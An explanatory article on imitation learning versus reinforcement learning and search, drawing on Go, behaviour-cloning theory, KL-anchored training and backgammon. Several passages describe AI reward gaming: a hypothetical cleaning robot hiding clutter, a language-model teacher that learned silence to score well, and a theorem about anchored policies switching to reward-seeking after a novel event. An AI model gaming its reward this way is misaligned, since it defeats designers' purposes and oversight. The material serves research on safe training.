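# Learning by trial and search versus imitating human experts: novelty and predictability in AI systems

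## Two ways for a machine to learn, and the trade-off said to divide them

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to choose actions, such as a move in a board game, a turn of a steering wheel or the next word of an answer. They learn to do this in two main ways. In imitation learning, developers train a system to do what a skilled person did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers often combine this trial and error with search, in which a program generates and scores many candidate moves or solutions before choosing one. Trial and search have a reputation for finding solutions that no human had thought of, and for failing in ways that no human would expect. Imitation is thought to produce competent but unoriginal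 systems whose behavior is easy to predict.

### One game, learned twice

Both methods have been applied to the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. A program needs some rule for choosing good moves based on the current position.

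Such a rule is called a policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table, though today it is usually a neural network. It may give a single action for each state or a probability for each available action.

One way for a machine to learn a policy is to copy people. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network on a database of professional games. Each training example, or demonstration, paired a board position with the move the expert played there. The network learned to predict the move from the position and was right 55% of the time, which equals the accuracy of a 6 dan human player.

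Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The developer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of network, defines a measure of how far the network's choices differ from the expert's, and adjusts the network to make that difference small. The result of the game does not affect the training, so if the expert blundered, the blunder counts as the correct answer. More elaborate methods include inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the demonstrations to infer what the expert was trying to achieve and then trains a policy to achieve it.

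AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, added the other way of learning. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to imitate human play, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted 57% of expert moves. They then duplicated the network and had the duplicate play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This is self-play, training in which a system's opponents or partners are copies of itself. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves the network had played a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss. Good moves in lost games therefore became less likely too, and it took very many games for training to favor good moves over bad ones. The resulting network won more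 than 80% of its games against the imitation network it had started from.

A demonstration identifies an action without showing how well it worked. A reward measures how well things turned out but doesn't indicate what to do, so an RL system has to explore by trying actions whose value is still unknown. Exploration allows it to find moves that appear nowhere in the human record, but as Gammelli and colleagues point out, it can also make RL costly or unsafe for a physical robot.

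### Search is a separate ingredient

Learning by trial changes the policy, while searching ahead for a move during a game examines one position and can leave the policy unchanged. Both involve trying many things, and the two are often confused in accounts of AI.

Learning and search can each work without the other. The cloned network of Maddison and colleagues did not look ahead, but it beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games and matched a program that simulated two million positions per move. AlphaGo's self-play network, also without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Conversely, the chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by searching with an evaluation rule that people had written by hand.

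The full AlphaGo combined learned networks with search. A policy network proposed promising moves, and the program searched a tree of possible continuations from them. It scored the resulting positions partly with fast simulated games and partly with a second network, trained on self-play games to predict the winner. It then played the move it had explored most often. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, a 2014 paper, describes this general design as more "human like" than brute calculation, because learned patterns rule out most moves immediately and lookahead examines only the rest.

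AlphaGo's search worked better when its candidate moves came from the network trained to imitate human experts than when they came from the self-play network, although the imitating network was much the weaker player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For judging positions, self-play gave better results. The program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 therefore drew its candidate moves from what it had learned from human games and its judgement of positions largely from self-play, and used search to choose among the moves. Because such a program combines these methods, a surprising move by it is not evidence for trial and error alone.

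### The recipe for a language model

Most working systems mix imitation with trial, and large language models are the most familiar case. Developers first produce a base model by training a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. This stage is already imitation, with whoever wrote the text serving as the expert, skilled or not.

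A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, along with stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later stages of training, stopped after giving the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

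Those later stages usually come in a fixed order. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies demonstrations of good answers, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. Preference tuning then pushes it towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rank above the alternatives. The last stage is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests to pass. Verma's handbook on these stages, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes them as teaching form, then taste, then judgement.

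Few developers publish their whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports initial training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and all the later stages together took about 9 days. Training time is a poor measure of influence on behaviour, and the team later got a better model by running the RL stage for longer. Still, the RL stage began from a model that had already learned a great deal from people.

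It is less clear how much of this counts as imitating human experts. The demonstrations for Olmo 3's reasoning model included synthetic examples with long chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so part of what the model copied did not come directly from people. The team also built a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, that skips the fine-tuning stage and goes straight from base model to RL. This variant does not learn purely by trial and search either, because its base model was trained on human text, and on some instruction data and worked reasoning that the team added to the last part of base training.

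### The claim about novelty and predictability

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a small experiment that imitation and learning by trial "fail in complementary ways". The experiment trained a language model to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 examples with human-written fixes. Training the model to copy the fixes led it to make small, local edits that often failed to remove the bug. Training it only to pass the tests produced more working programs, but the model tended to rewrite them from scratch, despite explicit instructions not to.

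The trade-off is a much broader version of that contrast and combines three claims. The first is that trial and search find good solutions that experts had not found, and that imitation does not. The second is that people can foresee an imitator's behaviour, especially its failures, better than that of a system trained on reward. The third, which is the trade-off in the strict sense, is that whatever lets a system go beyond its human examples also makes it hard to foresee, so a developer can gain novelty only by giving up some predictability, and vice versa.

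Researchers have stated parts of this trade-off explicitly. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, that the same optimisation process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that an imitator's main aim is to replicate the expert's behaviour, not to discover new or superior strategies. The survey also covers exceptions, methods that start from demonstrations and then improve on them.

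The link is the weakest of the three claims, because it does not follow from the other two even if both are true. Dharna and colleagues treat surprising discoveries without surprising harm as a goal for research, which would make no sense if the trade-off were unavoidable. Damani and colleagues later trained a model on both signals at once. A repair earned a reward only if it passed the tests, and the reward was proportional to a second network's estimate of how likely it was that a human had written the repair. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, matching training on the tests alone, while the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Small edits are a modest form of predictability, and bug fixing leaves little room for discovery, but in this one task the model did not have to give up one to get the other.

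### What counts as creative

For this trade-off, a solution counts as creative only if it is both new to experts and good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the idea has since become part of ordinary Go knowledge.

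Plenty of surprising or impressive behaviour fails one half of the test, because it is either not new or not good. Random moves are often new but rarely good. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered traditional corner sequences through self-play, and these were good, but people had known them for centuries. Reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, is harder to classify because it can be both new and high-scoring. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible, and which hides things in the wrong cabinets. "Good" therefore has to mean good for the designers' purpose, regardless of the reward they wrote. In Go the reward matches the purpose, which is to win, but in other tasks somebody has to check whether high-scoring behaviour does what the designers wanted.

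### Three meanings of "predictable"

One kind of predictability is being able to guess a system's next action. For game programs, the usual measure is the move-match rate, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move a human played. Even strong human players match professionals only a little over half the time, so a low rate need not mean that a program is strange. A second kind is knowing in which situations the system will fail and what it will do then. A third is a guarantee that the damage cannot exceed some limit, whatever the system does.

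A system can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Hardly anyone can guess the next move of a superhuman Go program, but the worst possible outcome is a lost game, because the program can only place stones. A car that runs on a cloned driving policy may be the opposite. A passenger could guess nearly everything it does on an ordinary road and still have no idea how it will react to a situation that no demonstration covered.

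Gammelli and colleagues explain how a cloned policy gets into such situations. Its small errors add up and lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited. With few or no examples to guide it there, it may fail catastrophically. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use.

People nevertheless expect to foresee an imitator's failures because they know from experience how people err. Tired drivers react late, and hurried programmers forget the unusual case. A system that copies people should err in the same ways, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that imitators can reproduce a flawed expert's mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience with reward-trained systems, whose mistakes often depend on a gap between the reward and its purpose that the designers overlooked. Expecting an imitator to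 make familiar mistakes is reasonable to the extent that it copies people faithfully. But a demonstration records what the expert did without recording why, and two policies can agree on every recorded example while differing everywhere else.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematics can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as how far a policy can stray from a human model when training penalises every departure from it, but it doesn't show whether a real network meets those assumptions. Board and video games that programs have learned both by trial and search and by imitating people come closest to a controlled experiment on the training method, but their rewards are exact, unlike most rewards outside games. Games and driving in which a machine must fit in with people can show what problems unfamiliar behaviour causes when others have to respond to it.

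Experiments on language models provide evidence on whether reward training creates new abilities or mostly brings out what the models had already learned from human text. Collections of discoveries and failures prove that something can happen but give little idea of how often, because people write down what surprised them. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 cases for being surprising. Tests of human foresight measure predictability directly, but only for the people and systems that took part. For AI far more capable than today's, there are so far only arguments, including the case for learning from experience instead of human data, and their strength depends on their premises.

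## What the mathematics predicts about novelty and predictability

Imitation and trial-and-error learning differ in what training maximises. Write s for a situation, a for an action, and π(a | s) for the probability that a policy π gives to that action in that situation. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy under which the expert's recorded choices are most likely:

maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

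RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode of H steps:

maximise J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here r₁ is the reward at step 1, and E means the average over episodes in which π itself chooses the actions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use both expressions. They train a clone by likelihood and then measure how much less reward it earns than the expert.

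Suppose that experts choose a usual action 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and that the usual action earns a reward of 1 and the odd one a reward of 2. A perfect clone also takes the odd action 1% of the time, because the likelihood contains no term for results. A perfect reward maximiser takes it every time, whether the extra point reflects a discovery or a mistake in the scoring, because J depends only on reward and not on what people do. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that plain reward maximisation likewise makes a language model's varied output collapse.

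The reward maximiser is in one sense more predictable than the clone, because anyone who knows the rewards can say exactly what it will do, while the clone's actions still vary. The maximiser surprises people who expect it to act as an expert would, and people who are wrong about which action scores best.

### How small errors of imitation add up

A clone can quickly drift away from its demonstrations. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated course at each step, its chance of still being on course after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

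The harm from a departure depends on the task. In the worst case, the clone never recovers and gets every later step wrong. Let ε be the chance of departing at each step and T the number of steps. A departure can happen at any of T steps, has a probability of at most ε at each, and spoils at most T steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be only Tε. With a departure chance of 0.1%, the worst case is on average 4.9 wrong steps in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors.

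Ross and Bagnell proved the T²ε bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, then proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer trains a clone on the expert's demonstrations, lets the clone act, and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the clone reached. The developer then adds those answers to the training data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The data gradually come to include the clone's own mistakes and the expert's corrections.

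With this method the bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and errors grow only in proportion to length, but if a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

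Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. An ordinary clone of a human driver kept falling off, and more demonstration laps did not help because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its clone often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration began from that position. These were simple linear controllers, so the results are weak evidence of how often a modern network would get stuck. But they show that a clone can fail in a way that is not typical of its demonstrator, which weakens the case for predicting an imitator's failures from the expert's.

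### When the growth with length disappears

For years researchers took the T²ε bound to mean that cloning was fundamentally unsuited to long tasks. Foster and colleagues found that much of the problem came from the way earlier analyses measured error. For a clone trained on the log-likelihood above, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward an episode can bring, N is the number of policies that training chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the episode does not appear.

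This is consistent with the 37% figure, which assumes that the error per step stays at 1% regardless of episode length. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode. That chance shrinks with more demonstrations, whatever the episode's length, so the bound allows less error per step in longer episodes. The proof counts the episodes in which clone and expert disagree at least once. Until they disagree, they pass through the same situations, so the count is the same whichever of them is acting, and the proof adds no further error for moving from the expert's situations to the clone's.

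The result requires the expert to always make the same choice in the same situation, and the policies available to training must include the expert's own. The clone must use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, and the total reward must stay within a fixed range as episodes get longer. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with episode length and the possible loss grows in proportion. If the expert also varies its choices at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

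In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the clone's loss did not grow as the task got longer. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which the team attributes to longer strings requiring a more complex expert. The experts were all neural networks, and each clone had the same design as its expert. This guaranteed that an exact copy was possible, a guarantee that no one can make when the expert is human.

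Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that error grows with length again when no available policy matches the expert exactly. They constructed cases in which a good approximation to the expert exists, yet training on the log-likelihood selects a policy whose error increases with length. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but the method that extracts it is impractical. For one simple family of models, they proved that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth, given a standard assumption from cryptography. Since next-token prediction is a form of behaviour cloning, the result applies to base models as well as to robots.

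Imitation is harder still when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a clone's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own, if the clone responds smoothly and without randomness. In their construction, two physical systems fit the same demonstrations, and each needs corrections that would destabilise the other. A clone that imitates the expert well has to make some correction, but the demonstrations don't identify which system it is in.

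More complicated policies can escape this result. One common method is action chunking, in which a robot predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before looking again. Even simple cloning works when the demonstrations vary enough to cover the surrounding situations.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that a person's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, and harder from the current one. A policy that chose every action from an old image did as well as one that used chunks. People's actions evidently depend on more than what they currently see. A clone that uses only the current image therefore cannot copy them exactly, which violates one of the conditions under which errors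 stop growing with task length.

When the conditions hold, the clone's episodes as a whole resemble the expert's, and someone who knows the expert can predict them. The bounds limit how much reward the clone can lose if the conditions fail, but they do not identify the mistakes it will make.

### How an imitator can outperform its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that an imitator that reproduces its training data faithfully cannot outperform the best expert it learned from. If the data mix several experts in equal shares, a perfect clone gives each action the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

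That limit no longer applies if the system always takes the most likely action. Consider three experts who answer yes-or-no questions, are each right 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. A clone that gives each answer as often as the experts do is also right 70% of the time. The majority answer is right 78.4% of the time, because all three experts are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. A generative model can produce the majority answer when run at low temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely output. If the experts all made the same mistakes, the majority would be no more accurate than a single expert.

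Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in chess. They trained networks to predict the next character in records of human games on Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks received no reward and were not told the rules. At a temperature close to zero, a network trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A third, trained on players up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The team also measured how much players varied their moves in common positions and found less variety in the data with the higher limit. This fits the theory, because a vote can cancel errors only if they differ.

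Low temperature helped the network trained on the weakest players a great deal in a few positions and very little in most. On average, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points. We would expect this if weaker players usually move reasonably and blunder at different moments, because a vote among them removes the blunders without adding any move they didn't already favour. The team says explicitly that this is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

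In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this cancelling of errors from two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. They trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The true answer could be the most common one without being a majority, because the false answers were spread across many alternatives.

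Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who write mostly about what they know. A model can then learn each subject from the people who understand it and end up with broader knowledge than any of them. It can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. For example, if one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model that learns to chain facts can name the river.

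This kind of combination is new to each expert, so imitation can produce something new. However, the parts and the pattern for joining them all come from people. A low-temperature imitator varies less than the people it copies, so it can become more skilled than any of them and also easier to predict.

### Reward training with a human anchor

Developers often combine the two objectives. In human-anchored RL, training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a policy that imitates people. Developers of language models use versions of this method, as do developers of agents for the board game Diplomacy. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If h is the human policy, then in any one situation

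KL(π‖h) = the sum over actions of π(a) × log(π(a) / h(a))

This is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The objective becomes

maximise E[r] − β × KL(π‖h)

where β is the price, in reward, of each nat.

The best policy has a simple form. Multiply each human probability by exp(r(a)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

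q(a) = h(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms of the formula for q and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(q(a)/h(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the terms containing h and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π‖q). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals q, so q is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of this proof for whole sequences of actions. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the human policy is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

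In the example from the start of this section, people choose the odd action once for every 99 times they choose the usual one. The formula multiplies these odds by exp(1/β), because the odd action's reward is higher by 1.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the odd action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.22 | about 94 | about 49% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

A developer can therefore turn an almost human policy into an almost purely reward-driven one by changing one number. The change promotes a discovery and a scoring error equally, because both appear in the formula only as a reward of 2.

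Overriding the anchor also takes less divergence than one might expect. Making the odd action certain moves the policy ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the human one. For an action that people take once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats, only three times as much for an action 10,000 times rarer. A limit of 1 nat still allows a policy to take that one-in-a-million action about 9.5% of the time. The anchor completely rules out only actions with a human probability of exactly zero, for which the divergence would be infinite.

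The penalty also depends only on how unusual an action is, not on its consequences. Two commands that people type equally rarely receive the same penalty, even if one lists the files on a computer and the other deletes them.

An anchor can also be too strong. An imitating policy that predicts human actions with too much certainty can prevent useful learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment with an imitating policy whose average action was reasonable, achieving 60% of the best possible performance. The researchers reduced how much the policy varied around that average. As the variation approached zero, even small departures from the average produced enormous penalties, training became unstable and the rewards fell.

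The formula is the closest mathematics comes to proving the trade-off. For a given reward and human policy, lowering β raises both the expected reward and the distance from human behaviour. Better human examples reduce the distance needed, however. If people already took the odd action 30% of the time, a policy certain to take it would be 1.2 nats from human behaviour instead of 4.6. Distance from human behaviour is also only one form of unpredictability, since the policy in the last row of the table is nearly certain to take one particular action.

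### An imitator that asks for help

DAgger and most theory about cloning assume that the task restarts, so a learner can crash and try again. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) removed that assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and asked whether an imitator could keep dangerous events unlikely while still learning.

Their imitator starts with a large collection of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it considers only a set of the most probable hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain in the set. One gives 90% to turning left and 10% to turning right, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator turns left with probability 60% and right with probability 10%. The remaining 30% of the time, it asks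 the demonstrator to choose. The more the hypotheses' probabilities differ, the more often it asks.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum even over an infinite future. They also proved that if an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. This guarantee provides predictability in the sense of a limit on harm, and it covers any event, including ones the designers never listed.

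The proof makes strong assumptions. The collection of hypotheses must contain the demonstrator's exact policy, which is almost impossible for a real person. The designers must set the threshold for taking a hypothesis seriously well below the prior weight of the true hypothesis, without knowing that weight. The result about unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

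The numerical guarantees are also weak. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. But with the threshold used in that simulation, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubed request probabilities exceeds 10^42. The method worked far better in this example than the proof guarantees, and the example satisfied the main assumption by design.

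### Why an anchor to a learned imitator can fail

The calculations with β assumed that the human policy was known. In practice, developers have only a model of it, learned from data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the anchor can fail because of this difference.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Training an imitator on human data makes whatever people do reasonably likely under the imitator, but it doesn't prevent the imitator from giving some probability to actions people would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, it is still an excellent model of them. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from its anchor but infinite divergence from the people the anchor is supposed to represent.

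The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the human data, and any simple event that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis in which people behave as in the first until the event occurs and then pursue maximum reward. Its program is longer by the instructions for recognising the event, computing the reward and searching for a good plan. No amount of data from before the event can separate the two hypotheses, because they make the same predictions until it occurs.

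If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the altered hypothesis keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The imitator must therefore assign at least that probability to a switch to reward-seeking once the event happens. An RL system that makes the switch adds only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of surprisal over its whole remaining lifetime. All of it comes when the system changes course, because the altered hypothesis predicts everything it does afterwards.

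Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Long after training, a system would still meet new situations that are easy to describe. More human data would do little to help, because it would use up these simple events extraordinarily slowly.

The theorem proves that a policy with near-maximal reward exists within a modest KL budget, but not that ordinary training would find it. The danger also depends on the premise that near-maximal reward is bad for people because the reward is flawed and the system is capable enough to exploit the flaw. The ideal imitator cannot run on any real computer, which the paper acknowledges as the main limitation of its negative result.

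To see whether something similar happens in practice, the team trained a policy on top of Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was another program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. A hard limit kept the whole conversation within 10 or 20 nats of the base model. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated its empty replies as neutral, which gave the teacher half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the base model occurred at the start, because once both sides were silent, the base model also predicted more silence.

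With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction with moderate success. A policy 10 nats from the base model can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than its distance from the base model suggested. Empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

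A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original base model to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and judged the base model more complex and unpredictable 96% of the time. Reward training had made the behaviour less human, but also simpler and more regular. Someone who had read a few transcripts could easily have predicted the next one, though few people would have predicted silence beforehand. The experiment confirms that an anchored system can exploit simple patterns that its imitator fails to rule out, but not that near-maximal reward generally leads to such patterns. The result was also only bad teaching, which is far less serious than the catastrophe the theorem is meant to warn about.

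The researchers propose replacing the ordinary anchor with the imitator that asks for help. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the true demonstrator does, as long as the true hypothesis is among the hypotheses it treats as plausible. Any policy within a certain distance of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator, and it cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when the paper appeared. The system would also sometimes have to stop and wait for a person, and the researchers accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people. They expect "decently superhuman performance" at best.

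### What the formulas leave to experiment

Whether an unusual, high-scoring action is a discovery or an error depends on how well the reward matches its purpose, which the equations here cannot determine. The theorems also do not establish how a particular network will behave in situations its demonstrations don't cover.

The formulas also don't measure how well people can foresee what a system will do. KL divergence compares probabilities, so two policies can be equally far from human play even if one follows an obvious shortcut and the other follows a plan that nobody understands. Researchers need experiments to measure what the formulas leave out, starting with the board games that programs have learned both by imitating humans and by trial and search.

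## Board games and StarCraft learned both ways

### Backgammon

Backgammon provided an early direct comparison between copying an expert and learning by trial. Two players each race 15 pieces around a track, moving by dice rolls. Landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the far end of the board, and a row of occupied points can block the way home. Because of the dice, each turn can go several hundred ways, too many for the deep lookahead that works in chess, so a backgammon program has to judge positions well.

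Gerald Tesauro of IBM first built Neurogammon, a neural network that learned to imitate experts from records of their play. Its input was the number of pieces at each location, plus a few hand-made features representing ideas that matter to experts. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) then replaced the expert with self-play. The new network estimated each side's chance of winning from a position. It scored the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the best score.

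It learned by temporal difference (TD) learning. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later gives White 70%. The later estimate is usually more accurate because the game is closer to its end, so training adjusts the network to rate the earlier position a little higher. The same correction also applies to the positions before that, with each given 70% of the weight of the one after it. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate. Some of the changes only reflect lucky dice, but luck evens out over many games, and the results gradually improve the network's estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

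To compare self-play with imitation, Tesauro trained networks of the same design each way, giving them only the raw board, without hand-made features. One group learned to copy the choices that Tesauro, himself an expert player, had made in more than 15,000 positions. The other group learned by playing itself. The imitators agreed with Tesauro more often on 500 test positions but played worse. Against Gammontool, a program of ordinary commercial standard, the best self-taught network won 66.2% of its games and the best imitator won 59.4%. A human beginner wins about 40% against Gammontool, and an expert about 75%. When the two networks played each other 10,000 times, the self-taught one won 55% of the games.

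Neither network searched beyond its next move, so this is an unusually clean comparison, but the amount of data differed greatly. The best self-taught network, which had 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output), played 200,000 games, or roughly ten million positions. A larger collection of expert moves might have narrowed the gap, but people would have had to record those moves.

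The same self-taught network tied with Neurogammon, winning 50% of 10,000 games. It pulled ahead after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encoded human ideas about what to look for on the board. This combination became TD-Gammon, the program that made self-play famous.

Another problem for the imitators was that they copied the expert's preference for slow blocking games, which often led to complicated positions that the networks could not judge properly. The self-taught networks tended to run and attack. Tesauro points out that a self-taught network at least practises the situations that its own strategy produces. The imitators' distribution shift was unusual because copying a good move correctly could cause it.

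### What backgammon experts learned from TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports three series of backgammon games between TD-Gammon and leading players. A game is worth one point, or more if the winner is far ahead or the players have raised the stakes. In 1991, the first version lost by 13 points over 51 games against three opponents, two of them former world champions. The second version, which had trained for longer and could look slightly further ahead, lost by 7 points over 38 games in 1992. A later version lost by one point over 40 games against the former champion Bill Robertie. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that TD-Gammon, with shallow lookahead, eventually surpassed the best human players.

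TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, almost every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used part of the roll to move a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit but quickly builds a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon rated it lower than splitting the two rearmost pieces by moving one a single step. Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992. A few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

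TD-Gammon both produced this idea and supplied the first evidence for it, through rollouts in which it played out each option thousands of times with different dice and counted the results. Success in tournaments is more independent evidence. Modern rollouts still favour the split for 4-1 and 5-1, but they slightly favour the old slot for 2-1, so experts had been less wrong about that roll than they came to believe.

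Robertie found that TD-Gammon's remaining mistakes were mostly small technical ones in the endgame and in decisions about raising the stakes. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought the program had a definite edge over people in vague, complex positions but was weaker in simpler ones where a person could calculate the answer. The positions people find hard were therefore a poor guide to where the program would make mistakes.

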